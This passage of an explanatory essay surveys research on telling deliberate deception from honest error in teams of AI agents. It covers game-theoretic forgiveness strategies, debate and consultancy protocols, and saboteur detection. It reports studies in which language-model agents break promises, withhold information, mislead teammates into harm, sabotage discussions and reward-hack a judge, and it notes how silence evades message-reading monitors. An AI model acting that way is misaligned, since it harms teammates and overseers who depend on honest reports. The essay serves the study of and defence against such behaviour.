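Each agent now retaliates for the other's last retaliation, and both average 2.5 instead of 3. This continues until another tremble either restores cooperation or leaves both agents defecting. In a long game with occasional trembles, the four possible combinations of moves are equally common, so each agent averages

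(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Making trembles rarer only delays the decline to this figure. Two agents that tossed coins to choose their moves would do equally well.

### Forgiving and making amends

One remedy is *generous tit-for-tat*, which forgives some defections at random. Write *T* for the score of a lone defector (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for a lone cooperator (0). The largest share of defections that an agent can safely forgive is

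*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

An agent that defects once gains *T* − *R* = 2. It then loses *R* − *S* = 3 in the next round unless its partner forgives it, which happens with probability *g*. The expected loss is therefore 3(1 − *g*), which at least equals the gain only if *g* is at most 1/3. An agent that always defects averages 1 + 4*g* per round, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation only if *g* is less than 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so a generous agent can forgive at most one defection in three.

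*Contrite tit-for-tat* instead relies on the agent that trembled to restore cooperation. An agent that defects without provocation cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the example, the coding agent would still defect in round 4, but both agents would cooperate from round 5 on. The coding agent doesn't need to know whether the defection was an accident. A deliberate defector that makes amends gains 2 and then loses 3.

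A third strategy, *tit-for-two-tats*, retaliates only after two defections in a row. The averages in the first column below are for games in which 10% of moves are trembles, and the other two columns are for games without trembles.

| Strategy | Average with a copy of itself | Average of a partner that always defects | Average of a partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
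| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.74 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | about 2.88 | 1 | 4 |

Two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89, so all three alternatives recover most of what tit-for-tat loses. But a deliberate defector can exploit leniency. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes a partner that defects every other round, and averages only 1.5 against it. Generous tit-for-tat averages 0.67 against a partner that always defects.

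Contrite tit-for-tat does well in every column, but it relies on the two agents agreeing about what happened. Suppose the coding agent wrongly believes that the testing agent skipped a check, and retaliates. The testing agent sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. The coding agent thinks its own retaliation was justified, so it sees a second unprovoked defection, and the two end up taking turns retaliating, like tit-for-tat players.

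### What people do when a defection may be an accident

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play versions of this game for money. In the main version, a computer flipped one move in eight. Players learned when it had flipped their own move, but not when it had flipped their partner's. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

People were more patient when a defection could be an accident. When cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost, 66% of players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, compared with 42% when the computer never flipped players' choices. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. The most common cooperative strategies were to retaliate after two or three defections, and only about 7% of players used tit-for-tat. FORRT's replication atlas lists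 one replication of the study, from 2016, which was successful.

Some players reported trying to exploit this patience by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. Fudenberg and colleagues included this strategy in their statistical estimates but found no measurable number of people using it, although their method can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players use. Defecting throughout was more common, and about 23% of players did so at this level of return.

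Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, then tested what would happen if players could see their partner's intended move as well as the actual one. They compared these games with games where intentions were hidden and games without flipped moves. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative:

| Benefit to partner, relative to cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No flipped moves |
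|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing partners' intentions restored cooperation to roughly the level of games without accidents. When a partner's intention and action differed, players' next moves matched the intention 82% of the time. At the lower return, about 15% of players also punished accidental defections. At the higher return, about 19% forgave partners who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

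These results suggest that a team could gain a lot from knowing whether a false report was deliberate. But the players learned their partner's intentions from a computer that always told the truth. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players state their own intentions. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least once. Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when they were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that free messages help only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

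### Language models that can explain a defection

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a similar experiment with copies of the language model Gemma-3-12B. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a program flipped 10% of their moves. In half the games, each agent could send its partner one sentence per round.

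Each agent had one of three personas. The neutral agent had no special instructions. The benevolent agent cared about its partner's score as much as its own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend itself against exploitation. The deceptive agent cared more about its own score and had permission to mislead its partner when that served its interest. For each pairing of personas, the researchers ran 15 games with messages and 15 without.

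They measured how much an agent's message revealed about its next intended move, beyond what the last visible moves revealed. A message that settled a choice between two equally likely moves would carry 1 bit of information. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits, and those from deceptive agents carried 0.02. The deceptive agents promised to cooperate in most rounds, whether or not they were about to do so. They broke 84% of these promises, while neutral agents broke 1.1% of theirs and benevolent agents broke none.

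A receiver would find the difference harder to measure, because it sees the partner's actual moves, not the intended ones. With 10% trembles, even honest messages can carry no more than about 0.53 bits about a partner's actual moves. The receiver also needs many rounds to estimate how much information the messages carry. A deceiver that kept most of its promises and broke only those that were most profitable to break would also send informative messages.

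Messages also made neutral agents more forgiving. After both players had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated in different rounds, and by round 20 each had concluded that the other would not cooperate again. In a game with messages, one agent wrote that it was defecting but hoped both would cooperate afterwards, and they soon did.

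Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that messages help honest agents recognise accidents. But the agent in that example announced its defection, so the defection was not an accident. The prompts also listed each agent's actual moves without marking which were accidental, so an agent might not know that its own move had been an accident. The messages may have helped mainly by letting agents agree to start again, which doesn't require knowing why cooperation broke down.

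In this game, deceptive agents averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral partners, less than the 2.33 that neutral agents averaged with each other. The researchers also calculated what would happen if more successful personas gradually replaced less successful ones. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages, but without messages they could take over a population in about a quarter of the calculations.

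### Messages that help a free-rider

Messages had the opposite effect in a *public good game*, where everyone shares a benefit whether or not they help to produce it. In each round, four agents each chose either to harvest apples or to clean up waste. Only harvesters earned anything, but too much waste reduced the harvest for everyone.

| Group | Deceptive agent's score per round, without and with messages | Each other agent's score, without and with messages |
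|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 |

The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the other agents cleaned more often when it could send messages. They could have noticed the contradiction, because their prompts listed what every agent had done. But they had no way to punish the deceptive agent alone, because the whole group would lose its apples if they stopped cleaning. In the two-player game, an agent that stopped cooperating hurt only the partner that had betrayed it.

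The coding and testing agents are closer to the two-player game as long as each can refuse to help the other. If a larger team maintains one shared set of tests, an agent that neglects its part still benefits from everyone else's work. Recognising a deceptive agent then helps little unless the team can also exclude it.

### A probe that separated planned lies from trembles

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's internal activations to tell planned lies from trembles. They used 1,261 rounds in which the deceptive agent had promised to cooperate but ended up defecting. In 25 of these rounds it had intended to keep its promise, but the program flipped its move.

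The probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that used the facts in the prompt scored 0.76, one that used the agent's message scored 0.65, and one that used the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50.

The result is less impressive than it looks, even apart from the small number of trembles. The researchers recorded the activations as the model stated its intended move, before the program could flip it. The probe therefore only had to tell whether the model was about to write "Defect" or "Cooperate", and anyone who could see the model's original answer could have done the same.

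Honest errors at work usually begin inside the model. A testing agent that misreads a log and one that hides the failures both intend to write "all tests pass". To separate them, a probe would have to detect what the agent knew about the tests, not which answer it was about to give. The experiment also covered only one model, whose instructions permitted it to deceive.

### Comparing announcements with private plans

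An agent may break a promise because it changed its mind, rather than through a tremble or a lie. To test for this, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had five agents privately state in each round what they would do and what they would announce. The agents then made their announcements and acted. Groups of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick agents played six games for ten rounds each.

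How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but it broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had planned more than 90% of the breaches in advance. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi (2026) explains in *The Structure of Deception*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, that GPT-5.2 offered to volunteer and then backed out when others had offered too.

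A private plan can therefore show that an agent meant its promise when it made it. But an agent that expected somebody to read its plan could write an innocent one. Asking for a plan may also encourage planned deception. In another experiment in the thesis, nine models were assigned promises and had no planning stage. They broke 56.6% of the promises, mostly without acknowledging this in their reasoning.

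A false announcement sometimes harms no one. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama agents usually announced they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements but scored nearly 3 each, while GPT-5.2 agents that all ordered the expensive dish scored 2.

Agents may also disagree about what an announcement means. One Llama agent among four Claude agents in the same game scored 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent scored 2.62. Shi suggests that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while Claude treated them as non-binding. In some mixed groups, Shi and colleagues found gaps of up to 5 points that persisted through all ten rounds. Llama's trust in Claude rose during the games because Claude began to announce its selfish choices accurately.

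### Deceiving by staying silent

Agents in these games had to announce something every round, but in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, they could also stay silent. Four GPT-5.4 agents explored different regions, gathered supplies and tried to keep a settlement alive. Each saw only what happened in its own region. In some groups every agent's goal was for the settlement to survive, and in others it was to finish with the most resources.

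| Group | Messages classified as deceptive | Rounds with planned deception | Rounds with unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wanted the settlement to survive | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% |
| All wanted the most resources | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% |

The competitive agents planned deception much more often than the cooperative agents but sent about half as many messages. A monitor that read only the messages would wrongly judge the cooperative agents to be more deceptive. Across all the groups, including some with mixed goals, agents sent no deceptive messages in 61% to 93% of the rounds in which they planned deception, and instead withheld what they had found.

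The unplanned cases may include many honest errors. The classifier also counted a message as a fabrication if it described a region the sender had not visited, even if the sender was accurately passing on another agent's report. Cooperative agents might pass on more reports, which could account for part of their higher rate.

Silence is hard to interpret in an ordinary team too. A testing agent that doesn't mention two failures may be hiding them, or may think the coding agent already knows. A required field for failures would force it to either report them or make a false statement that others can check.

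### What an apology predicts

An agent that has let a teammate down can apologise, but a language model gives up almost nothing by doing so. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies predict better behaviour. They told pairs of agents how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. Both agents in each pair were copies of the same model.

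GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 almost always apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 such cases where the agents knew nothing about earlier rounds, both agents apologised and then both defected.

An apology can predict more cooperation or less, depending on the model. After Claude Opus 4.8 had defected against a cooperating partner, it cooperated next time in 73% of cases with an apology and 41% without one. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of cases with an apology and 94% without one. A receiver has to know how a particular model's apologies relate to its later conduct before giving them any weight.

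Some messages were also confused. In one, Claude suggested that both agents "cooperate" by choosing an option that meant defecting. A partner that compared the message with the scores might have suspected a trick, but Claude may have mixed up the options.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on some of its partner's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 had defected against a cooperating partner, it compensated the partner in 29 of 30 cases, and both agents cooperated afterwards in all 29. Gemini gave compensation in 8 cases, and both agents cooperated afterwards in all 8. But when Claude gave compensation, both agents cooperated in only 3 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologised without compensating. Mistral gave compensation every time, but then defected in 40% of cases, and its partner nearly always defected.

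These payments were hardly a sacrifice, because although the agents saw the adjusted penalties, the experiment ended after one more move and the transfer had no further effect. The experimenters had also assigned the earlier defections, so the agents had no intentions behind them to confess or conceal. The experiment shows whether apologies and payments predict cooperation, but not whether they distinguish accidents from betrayals.

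### When an explanation costs enough

A payment can distinguish an honest agent from a deceptive one if only the honest agent would be willing to make it. Suppose, with the original scores, that the coding agent will defect from now on unless the testing agent pays for its last defection. If the two expect to play ten more rounds, an honest testing agent gains 2 points a round from restored cooperation, or 20 in total. A deceptive one that plans to defect again immediately gains only 4, by scoring 5 instead of 1 in the next round. A payment between 4 and 20 points would therefore distinguish them. With only two rounds left, the honest agent would also gain only 4, so no payment could distinguish them.

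A patient deceiver is harder to exclude. If it cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, it would gain 22 points, so it would give up at least as many points as the honest agent. Giving up these points would show only that it expected the partnership to last.

The coding agent could also ask for compensation without using the request to find out why the testing agent defected. The coding agent lost 3 points from the defection, and the testing agent gained 2. If the testing agent hands over 3 points, the coding agent has lost nothing and the testing agent has gained nothing by defecting, whether it did so by mistake or on purpose. This is similar to contrite tit-for-tat, where the offender gives up 3 points in the next round.

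However, both approaches assume that the agent cares about losing points. Mistral's payments in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment did not reliably lead to cooperation, and a model that was never trained to keep points may care little about them. A deceiver may also want something outside the game. If the testing agent wants a dangerous change to reach a payment system, it could accept any penalty for a false report and still be better off.

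An honest agent can easily support some explanations that a deceiver would find hard to fake. If the testing agent blames a broken tool, it can identify the exact test run, and the coding agent can repeat it. But if the testing agent says it misread the log, it has no such proof, because the log would look the same if it had read the log correctly and hidden the failures.

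## Debate and questioning among agents

A testing agent that says it misread the log can't prove it, but the coding agent can question it or have other agents argue about its report. Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In one, two agents defend opposite answers before a judge. In the other, several agents discuss a question, revise their answers after reading one another's, and vote. Both are designed to find the right answer, so either can show that a report is false without showing why the agent made it.

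### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed adversarial debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable debaters each defend one of two possible answers to a question. After a fixed number of rounds, a weaker judge, which may be a person or a model, picks an answer. The judge may recognise an error it could not have found alone when the opposing debater points it out.

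Two agents could debate a disputed test report, one arguing that every test passes and the other that at least one fails, with the coding agent as judge. If the second agent quotes a log line that records a failure, the coding agent can check that line and reject the report. But a debater may defend a false answer only because it was assigned that side, so its behavior doesn't show whether the testing agent lied.

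Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge questions it, as when the coding agent questions the testing agent alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

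Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues got better results from debate in an experiment where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same benefit with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on problems where the judge could see everything the debaters could, so some of the early success probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. A coding agent that has not seen the test log is in a similar position to the judges who could not see the text.

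### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hidden evidence. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score for sorting correct from incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two.

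In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so the coding agent might gain as much from one independent review of the log as from a long exchange. But with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from those of the models' general ability.

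A critic can also mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that earned points when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and got the judge to reject almost every solution, even though most were probably correct. A team that rewards an agent for exposing errors could get false accusations in the same way.

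In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after showing them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Guessing would have scored 50%, so even after the debate they did only a little better than chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

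According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This could put a liar at a disadvantage, but an honestly mistaken agent also believes what it says. The coding agent might therefore find a mistaken agent more convincing than a liar, though it would be just as wrong to rely on either.

### Flaws that neither side can find

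Debate can fail even when both debaters know which answer is right. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

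Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Of these statements, 999 are true. Bob knows that one is false but not which one, so when he chooses a statement to challenge, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Alice then divides the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ranges, and they repeat the process until a range is short enough for the judge to check. After two rounds, the chance that Bob's chosen range contains the factor is only one in a million. The judge will almost certainly check a true statement and decide for Alice.

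Alice doesn't know which statement is false either. If Bob questions her about a particular range, she can sincerely say that it almost certainly contains no factor. An honest mathematician with one undetected mistake in a long proof could similarly defend nearly every step but not find the bad one. Unlike the mathematician, Alice knows her conclusion is false, but questions about individual steps don't reveal this. Bob would do better to ask what result she got from the quick test.

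Similarly, a testing agent might defend a faulty program with a thousand claims about its individual functions, only one of which is false. Neither the testing agent nor the coding agent may be able to identify the false one.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, *prover-estimator debate*, removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. Alice scores points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly said which way he erred.

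In the example, Bob can give each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. Alice has no better information, so she will almost always choose a range where his estimate is off by only 0.001, and she gains almost nothing. Bob can therefore defeat her argument without finding the factor. (In practice they would have to use far fewer ranges at a time. The bound on Bob's work includes the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* smaller claims, which is already about a billion for ten.)

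The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every step. Honest Alice is sure to be able to win only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of differing from its true answer. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is never more than

*ρ* × *ε*.

If two thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives *ρ* = 4. If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 1,000. A 0.1% doubt about each step could then make it certain that one is wrong.

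Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This stops the prover from winning with an obfuscated argument, but an honest agent with a correct but fragile proof will also lose. To avoid this, a testing agent could provide many overlapping tests, so that a mistake in any one of them would not overturn its conclusion. The protocol's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in how their main theorem defined stability.

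*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for each question. In this version of debate, Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too fragile, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but most of the 99 do not. Then at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so Bob has more than a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them.

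If the argument has *d* levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking all the papers at every level would mean checking 99³ (about 970,000) claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use only human judgements and no information about how people reach them.

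These are mathematical results, not experiments with language models, and they don't distinguish deception from honest error. In the proofs, Alice is "lying" whenever her claim is false, and she would lose in the same way if she sincerely believed it.

### One stubborn agent in a discussion

In a cooperative discussion, several agents first answer the same question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the group adopts the majority answer. The discussion has no judge, and the agents are supposed to share a goal.

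In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary in a group of three agents. They gave it a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round not to change its answer. The groups discussed general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds.

An adversary lowers a group's accuracy even if it persuades nobody. If three honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If one of them always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when the other two are both right, which happens 64% of the time. Because the adversary votes in both the first and last rounds, we can isolate the effect of persuasion by looking at how the group's accuracy changes between them.

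In groups of GPT-3.5 agents, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points during the discussion, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. GPT-4o agents resisted much better. Their accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and they agreed with the adversary less often by the end. Adding agents or rounds did not solve the problem. In most trials, the attack became stronger when the adversary drafted several arguments and sent the most convincing one, or had extra information about the topic.

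Amayuelas and colleagues do not distinguish a deceptive agent from a confidently mistaken one. Their instructions told the adversary which answer to defend but did not control what it believed, and an agent that sincerely accepted the answer might have argued just as hard. Testing whether the two argue differently would require a comparison group of agents that were wrong because they had received false information. The adversary was also unusually stubborn because it was reminded not to change its mind.

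Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested four subtler kinds of sabotage in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The results below are for teams whose agents all had equal status. The last column describes an honest agent that might behave the same way.

| What the saboteur did | Effect on the team | Honest agent that might look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for a defensible but inferior answer | Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 85% to 73% | One that is too cautious |
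| Steered the team towards a related problem | Accuracy on programming fell from 84% to 51% | One that misunderstood the task |
| Presented invented facts or software as standard | Accuracy on programming fell from 84% to 55% | One that misremembers a software library |
| Delayed the team with needless detail | Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 85% to 83%, but the team used 68% more text | One that is too thorough |

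Larger teams did worse in a separate test of the saboteur that changed the subject. Accuracy on programming fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. Once one agent had introduced the wrong problem, others tended to build on it, so the agent that had strayed furthest from the task by the end was not necessarily the one that had introduced the wrong problem.

Discussion can also go wrong without a saboteur. Carro and colleagues let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one. This happened even though the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. A team of identical agents may therefore talk an honest member out of a correct answer that a vote without discussion would at least have recorded.

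More discussion does not necessarily help expose a deceiver. In the *Among Us* games that Milkowski analysed, neither the number nor the length of discussions had much relation to whether the crew won. Crews did better when they voted players out. Impostors became more deceptive under social pressure, but this did not reliably help them win.

### Questioning suspects in stages

Xie and colleagues also built *AgentXposed*, which looks for saboteurs and then questions them. First, a language model reads an agent's role and early messages and scores it on six traits from HEXACO, a psychological model of personality. The traits include honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The system then updates the scores as the agent works, and begins questioning it if they have changed by more than one point on average.

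The third stage borrows from the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. The system asks about inconsistencies, presents evidence of possible deception, and plays down the seriousness of deception to encourage the agent to admit it. It bases each question on the previous answers and keeps updating the scores. How much the scores change determines whether the system identifies the agent as malicious.

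Across the four kinds of sabotage and three team structures, AgentXposed caught between 56% and 78% of saboteurs. Of the agents it flagged, 16% to 25% were not saboteurs. It was worst at catching agents that delayed their teams. It was much better at catching cruder attackers that confidently stated false facts.

The share of accusations that are false differs from the share of honest agents who are accused. The percentages fit a test with 80 saboteurs in each setting, in which the system caught 45 to 62 saboteurs and wrongly flagged 12 to 16 honest agents. If each saboteur had two honest teammates, the system falsely accused 7.5% to 10% of honest agents and was about 6 to 10 times as likely to flag a saboteur as to flag an honest agent. At those rates, if only 1 agent in 100 were a saboteur, a flagged agent would have a 6% to 9% chance of being one.

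AgentXposed would probably not clear an agent that was merely wrong. In Xie and colleagues' example, a team discussed a history question whose answer was the Battle of Badr. One agent argued for the Battle of Uhud, cited controversial historians and ignored the counterarguments. The system lowered the agent's scores for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, then asked it why it disagreed with the consensus. The agent became more conciliatory but still did not address the evidence, which the system counted as further confirmation. This agent was a saboteur, but an agent that sincerely believed the wrong answer could have behaved the same way.

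The questioner's instructions make this more likely because they direct it to explore "patterns of disagreement with consensus" and investigate support for inferior solutions, both of which are also common in honest mistakes. The published formula counts a change in either direction, so an agent that became more agreeable after admitting an error would also move away from its starting scores. An honest agent that gives in easily might also confess to a deception that never happened.

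The experiment could have tested this directly. Even teams without a saboteur got 15% to 24% of the general knowledge questions wrong, so some honest agents must have defended wrong answers. Xie and colleagues do not compare false alarms for honest agents that were right and those that were wrong. If most false alarms fell on honest agents that were wrong, the system would be detecting error more than intent.

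They also tried two responses to a detected saboteur. Removing the saboteur raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings but lowered accuracy on programming, perhaps because the team had lost a member. Reminding the saboteur of its role and the task brought smaller gains overall but improved programming by 2 to 4 points. A reminder might also help an honest agent that had misunderstood the task.

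### A warning that others doubt

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is the "death room". The game tells one agent which room that is, so that agent cannot be honestly mistaken about it. The other three don't know which room it is or that anyone has been told. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room, during which they can keep talking.

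An agent alone in a food room scores 2. Two agents who share a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point. If the agents spread out, one to a room, their scores add up to 5. If they all avoid the death room, the total can reach 6, but at least two agents have to share a room. The informed agent can therefore help the group by speaking up, but it may then have to share a room itself.

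Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times, for a total of 392 games. Nobody told them to deceive. A panel of three other models labelled the messages, and a program combined the labels with the agents' actions to classify each game. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same developer were not consistently more honest.

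This figure uses a broad definition of deception, covering any game in which the informed agent neither shared its knowledge nor used it to help the others. Claude Opus 5 usually proposed that another agent take the death room, while Grok 4.6 usually said nothing or went along with a plan that sent somebody there. Only four games were classified as involving a false statement or a false offer to take the death room. Silence alone does not establish strategic deception. Suggesting the death room to a teammate without a warning is stronger evidence, because the teammate will assume the speaker knows of no danger there.

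The instructions also told the informed agent that its knowledge was private and that its goal was to maximise its own score. A model might behave differently outside a game. When Casey and colleagues added that the death room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered, only Claude Opus 5's result changed much, falling from 100% to 76%.

Honest warnings often failed. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest and warned the others, about half of the warned agents openly doubted the warning. Claude Opus 5 did so 84% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 76% of the time. Of the agents that expressed doubt, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not.

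This association does not prove that doubt caused the harm. Casey and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to doubt or believe, and some models may be both more sceptical and more determined to keep their chosen room. The "honest" games also included vague hints and unexplained suggestions to go elsewhere, which might have caused doubt and given agents less reason to move. The group's plan had already sent only 15 of the 237 agents to the death room, and those agents expressed doubt less often than the rest, so the plan probably does not explain the doubt.

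The doubters also had good reason to be suspicious. According to their instructions, nobody could identify the death room by looking, and there was no mention of an informed player. A teammate that claimed to know could easily have been lying to keep a food room for itself, and the doubters could not tell from the message alone whether the warning was honest.

### Telling everyone that somebody knows

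Casey and colleagues then ran another 392 games in which they told all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, without saying which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. It dropped from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. When the informed agent was honest, another agent entered the death room in only 0.4% of games (1 in 229), down from 88%.

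Because the experimenters controlled this change, it is better evidence of cause than the link between doubt and harm, though it does not show exactly how the change worked. Casey and colleagues suggest that agents pressed one another to reveal who was informed, so the informed agent had to tell the truth or deny knowing. The announcement also made an honest warning more believable, since everyone now knew somebody could give one.

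Some agents responded by lying more openly. The number of games classified as containing a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information. The others could not recognise the lie when they heard it, because three agents could truthfully say the same thing. But others can check a denial later, just as they can check a false entry in a required field for failures. A coding team could tell every member that one agent has the full test log, and then ask each whether it has seen a failure.

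How an agent words its warning may matter too. In a separate experiment, Casey and colleagues used two methods to make the model Qwen3.6-27B more honest. One adjusted its internal activations while it was running, and the other trained it further. At the strongest setting, the first method produced longer warnings, which 4% of the other agents doubted, and nobody entered the death room. The second method produced short warnings, which 37% doubted, and somebody entered the death room in 22% of games. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so length might not be the reason.

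A deceiver can also give a convincing warning. In one game where all the players knew that one of them was informed, Claude Fable 5 admitted that it was the informed player and then named the wrong room. It also offered to share a food room to keep things fair.

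## Checking what the agent knew

A testing agent that reports that all tests passed has lied only if it knew that some had failed. Votes, track records and debates can show that its report was false, but they reveal little about what it knew. More direct evidence comes from the agent's answer to a neutral question, the reasoning it wrote before reporting, and the activity inside the model.

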